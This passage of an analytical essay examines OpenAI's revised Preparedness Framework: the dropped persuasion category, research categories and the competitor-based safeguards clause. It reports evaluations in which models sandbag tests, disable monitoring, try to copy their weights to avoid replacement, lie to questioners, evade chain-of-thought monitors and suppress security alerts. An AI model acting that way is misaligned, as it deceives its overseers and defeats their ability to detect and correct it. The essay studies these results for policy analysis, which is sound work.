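5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no one has a feasible way to repair it. Most persuasion fails. A campaign takes weeks, its opponents can answer it, and voters can change their minds before the next election. At the "critical" level this is much less clear, because people under the influence of such a model might not want anyone to repair the harm.

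The definition of severe harm cannot explain the removal by itself, because OpenAI had tracked persuasion under the 2023 standard for catastrophic risk, which was almost the same. The new wording is somewhat narrower, since the old phrase "severe harm" might include the loss of political freedom, while "grave injury" suggests physical harm. But a model at the old "critical" level would still meet the new definition.

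OpenAI's claim is reasonable for the models it had in April 2025, all of which it had rated "medium" or lower. But it did not apply this standard to the other risks it tracked. It also considered its models too weak to cause severe harm in biology or cybersecurity, yet it kept tracking both because future models might be capable of it.

Even if persuasion failed one or two criteria, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category. Some Research Categories are capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, which fits how OpenAI saw persuasion in February 2025. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category even though it wrote that no one could fully study that risk without classified information.

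### The objections and the defense

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, could accept moving nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories but was "definitely not okay" with leaving persuasion out of both the Tracked and Research Categories. Mowshowitz thought that including persuasion was one of the things that made OpenAI's first framework better than those of other companies.

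Mowshowitz thought the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion was "instantaneous or irremediable", which Meta had proposed first. That criterion has a sensible purpose, since society can often deal with a harm after it starts. But Mowshowitz argued that a very persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong, including that the model was not especially persuasive. The usual ways of noticing and fixing a problem would then stop working, possibly well before the "critical" level. OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions has the same weakness, because they depend on people whom the model can also persuade.

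This argument has some merit, but it relies on a capability that no one has demonstrated. Mowshowitz replied that a preparedness policy exists to track dangers before they arrive, so if OpenAI waits until the harm from persuasion is irremediable, it will start tracking too late.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes other critics. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher at Brookings and other institutions, said that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion could be existentially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Some of these harms are serious, but a danger to individual children differs in kind from the mass-casualty events the framework covers, and OpenAI could reasonably answer that its ordinary safety rules should handle it. That answer is weaker for authoritarian states, where a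 government could use persuasion on a whole population.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that helps people detect manipulated media, called it a mistake to downgrade deception as language models became more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". The revised framework still includes deception in its Research Category for undermining safeguards, but that category does not cover deception of the public, so Etzioni was right on that point.

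Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to it. The ratings offer some evidence that the systems were getting closer. In 2024 GPT-4o's text had only just reached "medium", and half a year later raters preferred the models' arguments to human ones in most comparisons. The tests were different, however, so they cannot show how quickly the risk was growing.

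The best defense came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. The researcher said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping with a chemical attack or a cyberattack, so it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious uses through the terms of service. Research at Cornell and MIT, which Goldman and Kahn mentioned, illustrates the ambiguity. Conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, but the same skill could be used to spread them. A test score cannot show how the skill will be used, whereas investigators who monitor real accounts can at least see who is sending what to whom.

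The defense is incomplete because terms of service do little against a customer who ignores them and avoids detection, and they do not apply to a model that manipulates people without being instructed to. OpenAI also didn't have to choose between testing and usage rules, since it had used both for more than a year.

### What researchers and OpenAI have learned since

Later experiments suggest that persuasion can be measured. In the largest, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The Decoder reported that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, and that 36–42% of the effect remained a month later. The 41–52% range compares the two formats and is not the share of participants who changed their minds.

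The researchers also compared how much a model's size and its post-training affected persuasion. Ten times as much computing power raised persuasion by only 1.59 percentage points, while two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger or more capable in general. This is another weakness of the 2023 rule that tied new tests to effective compute. It is also a reason not to rely on rules for users, because the developer controls the training.

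Personal information also matters to persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a preregistered study published in a journal in May 2025, had 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The topics varied in how strongly people felt about them.

When GPT-4 had this personal information and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. The researchers also reported this same advantage as 81% higher odds of changing someone's opinion (odds of 1.81 to 1 are 64.4%). Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than human opponents.

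This supports what OpenAI wrote in February 2025, that personalization was important and that its tests neglected it. It also suggests a better test, since a developer could run debates like these before releasing a model. They would be slower and more expensive than having two models play a game. They also wouldn't show whether a campaign could swing an election, and comparisons with human debaters can make the AI look better than it is if those people have little reason to try hard. But testing is still possible, and the expense is a reason to test less often or to improve the tests.

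None of these results is close to the old "critical" level, which required a model to be able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. A model that wins 64% of uneven debates is a strong debater, but it does not have that ability. It is difficult to judge whether such a model could already have reached "high", because OpenAI never set a numerical threshold for "country-wide change agent".

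On 25 April 2025, ten days after the revision, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that showed how a model can influence people without being asked to. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards acknowledged that it had no release test for sycophancy.

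Both sides of the dispute can cite this episode. OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed it within days, so the harm was neither irremediable nor close to severe by the framework's definition. But users discovered the problem only after the update had reached a very large number of people, and no terms of service could have prevented it because the users had done nothing wrong. The episode is at least a counterexample to the idea that rules against misuse cover everything in the old persuasion category.

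OpenAI later added related tests but did not return persuasion to the framework. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included measurements of sycophancy. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, covers conversations with people in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behavior it wanted. These tests deal with a model's effect on a vulnerable person, which was one of Radsch's concerns, but they do not measure how well the model could change the political views of a population.

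### Which explanation fits best

OpenAI gave up the old levels and tests because it had rethought them internally. The levels were vague, the tests gave conflicting results, and OpenAI had admitted in two system cards that it was missing important parts of the risk. OpenAI's evidence came from influence operations it had found in 2024. Sandhini Agarwal, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, told Axios that the changes to the framework were meant to shift the company's efforts toward safeguards. It is hard for a safeguards team to work on a category that has no good test.

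But in February OpenAI was looking for a way to "better assess" persuasion. A reader of the two cards would have expected new tests, or at least a Research Category. Seven weeks later OpenAI had announced neither, and its short explanation did not mention the measurement problems. Something else probably contributed to the decision to remove persuasion.

The government's retreat from countering disinformation is a plausible reason for the removal. On the day he returned to office, Trump signed an order against "federal censorship", in which he accused the Biden administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting disinformation. In February the Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation on 16 April, the day after OpenAI published the revision. If OpenAI had kept rating its models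 on their power to affect elections, it could easily have been drawn into this dispute while it was asking the White House for protection from state laws.

The timing fits well, but no one has produced direct evidence that officials asked for the change or that OpenAI made it to please them. If OpenAI wanted to look uninterested in disinformation, it left in place much that the same officials might have disliked. It still prohibited political manipulation, and the framework linked to its February 2025 report on influence operations.

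Rivalry could also have played a part, since OpenAI had accepted a limit that its main competitors had not. The limit had never stopped a release, because no model had scored above "medium". But a later model might soon have scored "high", and OpenAI would have struggled to bring that score back down. OpenAI can train a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but in the persuasion tests the models did not refuse, even after safety training. Making them less persuasive in general would also have made them worse at writing advertisements, sales emails and essays. Etzioni's suspicion about revenue therefore has some basis, although a careful designer might also want to replace a rule that could block a product for writing well.

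Google DeepMind faced the same administration and competitors, yet it added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, so neither political pressure nor competition made OpenAI's removal of persuasion unavoidable. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had lost confidence in its persuasion tests and had little reason to pay for better ones, because the government was hostile and the category could have become an obstacle to releases.

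## The new research categories, and where autonomy and nuclear risks went

OpenAI gave persuasion no category in the 2025 version but created Research Categories for five other capabilities. Two of them, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, were new to the framework. The other three had belonged to risks with thresholds in the 2023 version: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI called all five "future-facing", which describes the two new ones better than the three it had promised in 2023 to grade.

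### The five categories

OpenAI gave two reasons for making a capability a Research Category. Either researchers cannot yet measure it rigorously, or it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on elsewhere. For each category OpenAI listed a "potential response":

- Long-range autonomy. The model can carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause the kind of harm described in a High threshold. An example is a complete cyberattack, including tricking people where the attack requires it. If the model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a "misalignment" safeguards report, which deals with the danger that the model causes harm on its own.
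- Sandbagging. The model can and does perform so differently in tests than in real use that the tests become invalid. For example, it might give wrong answers about virology on purpose. OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation. The model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, pay for its own operation and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, whether or not anyone told it to. OpenAI would turn this into a Tracked Category.
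- Undermining safeguards. The model can and does work against the protections placed on it. It might deceive its overseers, collude with an AI monitor or plant weaknesses in the code that runs the safeguards. If the model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards still hold.
- Nuclear and radiological. The model gives real help with making a radiological weapon, or with developing or obtaining a nuclear one undetected. OpenAI would strengthen safeguards, and consider going further, in consultation with the US government.

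OpenAI also promised to work out how each capability could lead to severe harm, develop better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. But OpenAI set no capability level that would trigger a response and no timetable for the reviews. As Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish test results only for the Tracked Categories.

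The definition of autonomous replication covers only severe harm that a model causes without using a capability from the Tracked Categories. A model that spread by hacking other companies' servers would fall under cybersecurity, which still has thresholds. The demotion therefore affected only the remaining cases, such as a model that rents servers with money from fraud.

### How OpenAI split model autonomy

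The old "model autonomy" category graded several different skills on one scale. OpenAI moved them to different places:

| Skill in the 2023 version | Old level | Where it went in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining actions together, for example to rent a server | Medium | Closest to long-range autonomy, a Research Category |
| Open-ended machine-learning work toward self-improvement | High | AI self-improvement, a Tracked Category |
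| AI research with no human involved | Critical | AI self-improvement, a Tracked Category |
| Breaking out of OpenAI's security | Critical | Mostly cybersecurity, a Tracked Category |
| Surviving and copying itself with little instruction | Critical | Autonomous replication and adaptation, a Research Category |

OpenAI kept self-improvement because it could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities in a way that is hard to follow, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. It also pointed out that different skills need different tests. Research problems can show whether a model can do machine-learning research, but they reveal little about whether it could keep itself running on the internet. This is a good reason to grade the skills separately. Under the old scale, a model that excelled at machine-learning engineering but could not open a bank account would have received the same autonomy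 rating as a model that was good at both.

But OpenAI could have split the category and kept a threshold for replication. It did not, because it considered the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy "not yet sufficiently mature". It was less strict about Critical thresholds, which it kept in every Tracked Category even though it had not worked out what safeguards any of them would need. It promised instead to halt development until it had specified some, and it could have made the same promise about replication.

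If a model acquired the skill, the 2023 version would have required OpenAI to stop ordinary development unless mitigations lowered the "critical" score. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would first have to create a Tracked Category, with new thresholds and the approval of its leadership, so it would be writing the rule after the model already had the dangerous skill.

### Why nuclear risks moved

The 2023 version graded nuclear and radiological risks together with biological and chemical ones, so a "high" score for nuclear assistance would have blocked a release. OpenAI stopped grading nuclear and radiological risks because, it said, a full study needs classified information. Although the basic ideas behind nuclear weapons are public, the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is secret. A builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply.

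The argument is sound as far as measurement goes. A test based on public information cannot show whether a model knows the secret parts, and the people who write it may not know which answers matter most. OpenAI had already admitted in its December 2024 system card for o1 that its nuclear tests used no classified information and that this limited what they could assess.

The argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, because secret designs are not the main obstacle to building a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. OpenAI gave no separate reason for moving these weapons. It expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, so it planned to focus its research on those first and apply the results to radiological risks where it could. A dirty bomb might also fail the severe harm criterion, since it would probably kill far fewer than thousands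 of people, but OpenAI did not say so.

OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and it tests those refusals. These tests don't measure the model's underlying capability, so OpenAI might not know how much the model could help someone who got around the refusals or stole its weights.

### What researchers knew about scheming by April 2025

OpenAI cited no research as its reason for adding sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, though plenty of relevant work existed. In October 2024, its competitor Anthropic published *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, which included tests for both.

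The results most relevant to OpenAI came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In December 2024 it published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, where "scheming" means pursuing a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. Apollo gave o1 and five other models a goal and a simulated job. While working, a model would find documents showing that its developers wanted something else, or planned to replace it.

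When o1 learned that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that someone was monitoring it, it tried to switch off the monitoring about 5% of the time. When it read that a new model would replace it, it tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights to another server about 2% of the time. When Apollo then questioned o1 about its actions, o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

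One of the six tests measured sandbagging directly. The models took a multiplication test after reading that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. o1 got 62% of the answers right, compared with 82% when it had a reason to do well.

Apollo had designed these situations to provoke scheming, so the percentages don't estimate how often o1 schemed in ordinary use. They do show that a model could deliberately lower its own score, which is a serious problem for a policy that relies on test scores. OpenAI included Apollo's findings in its o1 system card, so it knew about them six weeks before Trump's inauguration and the release of DeepSeek's R1.

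### The gap in the rules on misaligned models

OpenAI recognized that a model might work against its safeguards, so it had to decide which models needed protection against this. The main table in the 2025 version requires security against theft for every High capability. It adds safeguards against misuse for biology and chemistry. Only the cybersecurity row also requires safeguards against misalignment, which apply to "large-scale internal deployment".

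Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to internal use, since the 2023 version had a single sentence on alignment, but pointed out that only cybersecurity clearly triggers these safeguards. The omission is strangest for self-improvement, because a model that works as a research assistant for everyone at OpenAI would write much of the company's code, possibly including the code for its safeguards. OpenAI's example of undermining safeguards is a model that plants vulnerabilities in such code.

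The entry for long-range autonomy narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Read literally, it requires a misalignment report for any model with High capability in any Tracked Category, including biology. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI meant only those models that also have long-range autonomy, and that even the cybersecurity requirement might depend on such autonomy. OpenAI's list of arguments it accepts as evidence of safety gives this reading some support, since one of them is that the model cannot carry out tasks by itself. On either reading, the report is only a "potential" response, and OpenAI did not specify how much autonomy would make it necessary.

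OpenAI applied its rules for High capability in biology to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Its published summary of the safeguards covers two routes to biological harm, in which either a novice or an expert uses the model to make a known biological weapon. Both involve human misuse, and the summary does not discuss a misaligned model. The cybersecurity row first applied to a release in February 2026, almost ten months after the framework took effect, when OpenAI treated a model as High in that category, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

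Stein-Perlman also doubted that the safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI would accept "one or more" of five claims about a model for each route to harm. Two of the claims are that the model has good values and that it reliably follows instructions. OpenAI would rely partly on the model's observed behavior, but a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. OpenAI's entry on undermining safeguards does require its case to hold up against any such tendency OpenAI discovers, but a model that hid the tendency well enough would not trigger that requirement.

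### What the tests have found since

OpenAI followed up on sandbagging with a "Research Category Update" in the GPT-5 system card, which includes results from Apollo. OpenAI reported that Apollo ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments. GPT-5's reasoning version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3.

Most of these figures concern deception in general, although the heading was about sandbagging. In one test, Apollo Research pressured GPT-5 to report false results to keep an aircraft in service. It did so 3.4% of the time with an ordinary goal and 20.7% of the time when Apollo called the goal its only measure of success. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* does list cases of actual sandbagging, in which GPT-5 deliberately did badly so that no one would remove its capabilities.

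METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent three weeks evaluating the same model, GPT-5. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to significantly mislead researchers about its capabilities, sabotage AI development or replicate by itself. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. METR cautioned that it had not used rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have fooled it, though it thought this would take an unlikely leap in ability. It also pointed out that these dangers apply to a model in use inside the company, so it was already late to add protections by the time outsiders tested GPT-5.

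OpenAI gave further updates on sandbagging in its system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any task in one set of Apollo's tasks. But in another sandbagging test, the model wrote in about half the samples that it might be in an alignment test, which made good behavior hard to interpret. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI added an update on undermining safeguards, with work by Britain's AI Security Institute.

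The most worrying results came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI watches its models partly by having another model read their chain of thought, the reasoning that they write out before answering or acting. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Told to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it: share that a chain-of-thought monitor caught | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
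| Followed instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Math problems it could solve half the time without written reasoning, measured in time (British institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Flags for serious misalignment in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
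| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

Astra was much better at hiding misbehavior when someone told it to, but it misbehaved less when no one did. OpenAI's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards cover both ability and tendency, so both changes fall within the same categories.

OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model like Astra if it tried to sandbag. The first layer of its regular monitoring missed almost all of the deliberate failures on the dangerous-knowledge questions, even when it could see everything the model did. A deliberately wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks like an honest mistake. In its biology tests, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, much as the 2025 version recommends for sandbagging. This corrects for open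 refusals but not for deliberately wrong answers.

Sabotage was easier to detect. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding work and a secret task, such as disabling a monitor or transferring protected weights, and told it to hide what it was doing. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but a specialized monitor that also checked its actions caught nearly every attempt. Astra sometimes kept the company's regular system from raising the top-level alert that pages the security team.

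Another test is harder to dismiss because OpenAI did not tell Astra to hide its reasoning. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could see its actions still caught every attack.

The outside evaluators were cautious about the favorable results. Apollo had three days to test Astra. In 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about alignment in either direction. The British institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled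 out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

When OpenAI released Astra, it had not promoted any of the five research categories to tracked categories. It reported most of its results in these areas under alignment and monitorability, and its framework ratings covered only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. OpenAI instead addressed the risk of a misaligned model through the cybersecurity category. Because Astra had reached the Critical threshold in that category, OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, monitored all of the model's internal work that involved tools, and extended similar monitoring to most customers.

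OpenAI also wrote that it would not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned. This commitment is close to a threshold for undermining safeguards, but OpenAI did not specify the limit.

### Explaining the additions and the demotions

Internal rethinking best explains the two additions. The research on scheming came before the change of president and before R1, and it exposed a fault in a policy built on test scores. The additions also gave OpenAI new reasons to doubt its own favorable results, which would not help it compete. OpenAI later published evidence that its flagship model could evade its monitors, which also fits this explanation. However, the additions had no thresholds, so no result on sandbagging could block a release, and OpenAI released Astra after finding that it could not reliably detect sandbagging.

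OpenAI split model autonomy because it rethought the category, but that does not explain why replication lost its threshold. Competition could have played a part, because OpenAI and its rivals were starting to sell agents, models that work for long periods without supervision, and a rule against too much independence might eventually have restricted them. But the removed threshold was at the old "critical" level, and four months later METR still thought that GPT-5 was unlikely to reach anything like it. Removing it gave OpenAI flexibility for the future but probably did not allow any earlier release in 2025. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI had no good test for replication and did not want to commit to stopping development based on a bad one.

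The classified nature of the subject is enough to explain the change for nuclear weapons. OpenAI may have kept radiological weapons with them simply for convenience. Competition had little to do with the change, since few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of nuclear weapons. Government retreat is also a poor explanation, because weapons were among the risks that officials in Washington and London still cared about, and OpenAI made its response depend on more contact with the US government.

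OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is one sign that government pressure matters for the demoted risks. It sets risk tiers for loss of control, CBRN threats and harmful manipulation, which is close to the old persuasion category. OpenAI says the document is meant to meet "specific regulatory obligations", so the company was evidently able to write tiers for these risks when regulators required it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the old thresholds because officials had lost interest, but it makes it harder to accept the claim that the risks were too immature for thresholds.

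## The clause on adjusting safeguards when a competitor releases a high-risk system

The 2023 version limited what OpenAI could release regardless of what other companies did. Under the marginal-risk clause, Section 4.3 of the 2025 version, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by other available systems. The rationale is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

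### The four conditions

The clause applies only when the competitor's system has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, and OpenAI may then adjust its safeguards only in that category. A careless cybersecurity release would be no reason to weaken the safeguards for biology. OpenAI must also meet four conditions:

- Confirmation. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the competitor has done this. It can test a model that anyone can buy or download, but it can't easily see the monitoring and account checks behind another company's product. The clause also covers systems that a competitor has developed but not released, which would be even harder to confirm.
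- Overall risk. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It set no number for this.
- Public acknowledgement. OpenAI must say publicly that it is making the adjustment. It did not promise to name the competitor, list the safeguards it is dropping, or make the announcement before the release.
- More protection than the competitor. OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim. It did not specify who would receive the information or how to compare two sets of safeguards.

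OpenAI makes the decision through its usual process, so no one outside the company has to agree. OpenAI did not promise to restore its old safeguards if the competitor later improved its own.

The clause affects only the safeguards OpenAI requires after a model has reached the High threshold. A competitor's release cannot change how OpenAI rates its own model in biology, because the High threshold in that category compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

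Some coverage made the clause sound much looser than it is. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This leaves out all four conditions and the requirement that the rival's model lack comparable safeguards. Their article later quotes the sentence in OpenAI's announcement about adjusting its requirements, but not the next one, which gives the conditions.

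The summary is also misleading because it understates OpenAI's discretion by suggesting that a rival must go first. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can release a Critical model whenever it considers the safeguards sufficient. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, it planned to release the model with stronger safeguards.

### A quieter route in Section 4.2

Section 4.2 sets out how the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group considers the model's capabilities, the harm they could cause, the safeguards, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

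OpenAI makes this assessment for every release that needs safeguards, whether or not it uses the marginal-risk clause. Section 4.2 doesn't require OpenAI to rigorously confirm the competitor's conduct, to stay more protective than the competitor, or to announce that the competitor's model affected the decision.

For example, suppose OpenAI normally wants safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and it has a model whose safeguards stop 90%. Under Section 4.3 it could lower the requirement to 90%, but it would have to announce this. Under Section 4.2 the advisory group could conclude that 90% is sufficient because a similar model is already on the market. Customers would get the same product either way, but Section 4.2 has no specific requirement to tell them about the adjustment.

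One reply is that Section 4.3 is the more specific rule, so OpenAI arguably has to use it whenever it weakens safeguards because of a competitor's conduct. Another is that OpenAI promised, for major releases, to publish its reasoning and any context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If a competitor's model was decisive, OpenAI should disclose that.

The conditions in Section 4.3 are much less binding than they look, because OpenAI may summarize or redact what it publishes, and a group that weighs four factors together can easily say that none was decisive. The change log also describes marginal risk as a general focus that includes "other systems available on the market", so OpenAI did not see the comparison with competitors purely as an emergency measure.

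### What one company's restraint is worth

The marginal-risk argument is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose 100 people a year want to use an AI model for a severe cyberattack. None would succeed without a capable model, each would have a 1% chance with an unprotected one, and OpenAI's safeguards would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| Situation | Expected attacks a year with OpenAI's safeguards | Without them | Attacks the safeguards prevent |
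|---|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI has such a model | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A competitor offers an unprotected model, and all 100 people would switch to it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A competitor offers an unprotected model, and only 20 would switch | 0.28 | 1 | 0.72 |

The marginal-risk argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest if every would-be attacker would switch to the competitor's model, because OpenAI's safeguards would then inconvenience its customers without preventing any attacks. But if OpenAI has far more users than the competitor, many would-be attackers may never have heard of the other model or may not know how to run it. If 80 out of 100 stay with OpenAI, its safeguards still prevent 80% of the attacks they prevented when it was alone on the market.

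The value of OpenAI's restraint therefore depends on how many attackers would switch to the competitor's system, which is very hard to measure. A skilled hacker can probably find and run a model with downloadable weights. The High threshold in biology is about novices, who may be more likely to use whatever product they already have. ChatGPT is among the most widely used AI products, so OpenAI's safeguards will often still matter.

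The same numbers show why OpenAI needed more than one condition. Suppose that 20 people would switch and OpenAI's weakened safeguards stop half of the attacks instead of nine in ten. OpenAI would still be more protective than a competitor with no safeguards, but the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.28 to 0.6 a year, which the overall-risk condition should forbid. If all 100 people would switch, however, OpenAI could remove every safeguard without increasing the overall risk, and only the promise to stay more protective would prevent it from doing so.

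The argument also assumes that the danger comes from people who can choose between models, which is not true of misalignment. If two companies each run a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 2%, and carelessness at one company does not make safeguards at the other less useful. OpenAI did not limit the clause to human misuse, but an honest assessment of overall risk should still rule out weaker protection against misalignment in most cases.

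### Whether the clause leads to a race to the bottom

Suppose there are three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and Birch's stop 90%. Cedar then releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 40%. Customers dislike refusals and identity checks, so every company would like to be a little less strict than the others.

| Step | No duty to stay more protective | All three follow the duty | Only Alder and Birch follow it |
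|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar releases its model | Cedar 40% | Cedar 40% | Cedar 40% |
| Birch responds | Birch 35% | Birch 41% | Birch 41% |
| Alder responds | Alder 30% | Alder 41% | Alder 41% |
| Cedar moves again | Cedar 25% | Cedar stays at 40% | Cedar 10% |
| Birch and Alder respond | Both below 25% | Both stay at 41% | Both 11% |

Without the duty to stay more protective, the companies can keep undercutting one another until they have no safeguards left. This cannot happen if all three follow the duty, because a company that lowers its safeguards must keep them stronger than those of the competitor it is responding to. Its adjustment therefore never lowers the weakest safeguards on the market. Cedar cannot use the clause because no competitor is less careful.

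But Cedar can ignore the duty, since OpenAI's framework does not bind other companies. Alder and Birch could then fall from 95% and 90% to 11% and still keep their promise, because they only have to stay slightly above the least careful company.

The overall-risk condition could prevent this if the companies applied it strictly. If Alder had most of the users, for example, a fall to 41% would clearly make attacks more likely. But Alder would make that judgment itself, while losing customers. It could also lower its safeguards in small steps. If it considered any increase in risk below 10% not meaningful, five such steps could raise the total risk by about 60%.

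Real safeguards are also harder to rank than percentages. Alder's model might refuse harmful requests more reliably while Birch checks users' identities more strictly, so each company could call the other less protective and lower its own standards. An outside assessor could settle such disputes, but OpenAI did not commit to using one.

### The critics and the defense

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He mostly criticized companies for racing to build AI smarter than people despite admitting the danger, and did not address the clause's conditions. A promise to stay more protective than a competitor limits one kind of race, but not the race to build more capable models.

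Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also predicted a race to the bottom and said the company was signaling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone". Marcus was right that the clause made OpenAI's commitments conditional, but they had never been permanent, because OpenAI could already rewrite the framework without outside approval. He also argued that competitive pressure, not safety, drives the company's decisions. The duty to stay more protective counts against the strongest version of this claim, because a company that cared only about competition would have no reason to include it.

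The defense of the clause is that companies would follow a careless competitor anyway, so it is better for them to say so in advance and accept some conditions. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the clause "good", particularly the promise to stay more protective and to share evidence of this. Stein-Perlman did not trust OpenAI to keep the promise, but thought a public commitment was better than nothing. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, since the admission would not break its own policy.

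This is a reasonable defense of the public acknowledgement but a weaker one of the permission. If OpenAI had promised not to follow a careless competitor, breaking that promise would have been embarrassing, and the embarrassment might have helped employees who wanted to keep the safeguards. With the clause, those employees would have to argue about how many attackers would switch to another model. Stein-Perlman thought this mattered little because the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI anyway.

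### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under Section 4.3 by early December 2026. One of its many system cards might briefly mention one, but a public acknowledgement that almost no one noticed would hardly serve its purpose. The lack of an announcement is good evidence that OpenAI has not formally used the clause. It is much weaker evidence that competitors' models have not influenced its decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group can consider them under Section 4.2.

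OpenAI had an early opportunity to invoke the clause when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card on 9 July 2025. Eight days later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as having High capability in biology. It applied the safeguards it required at that level and did not cite xAI as a reason to weaken them. This is only modest evidence of restraint, since OpenAI would first have had to confirm that Grok 4 had High capability.

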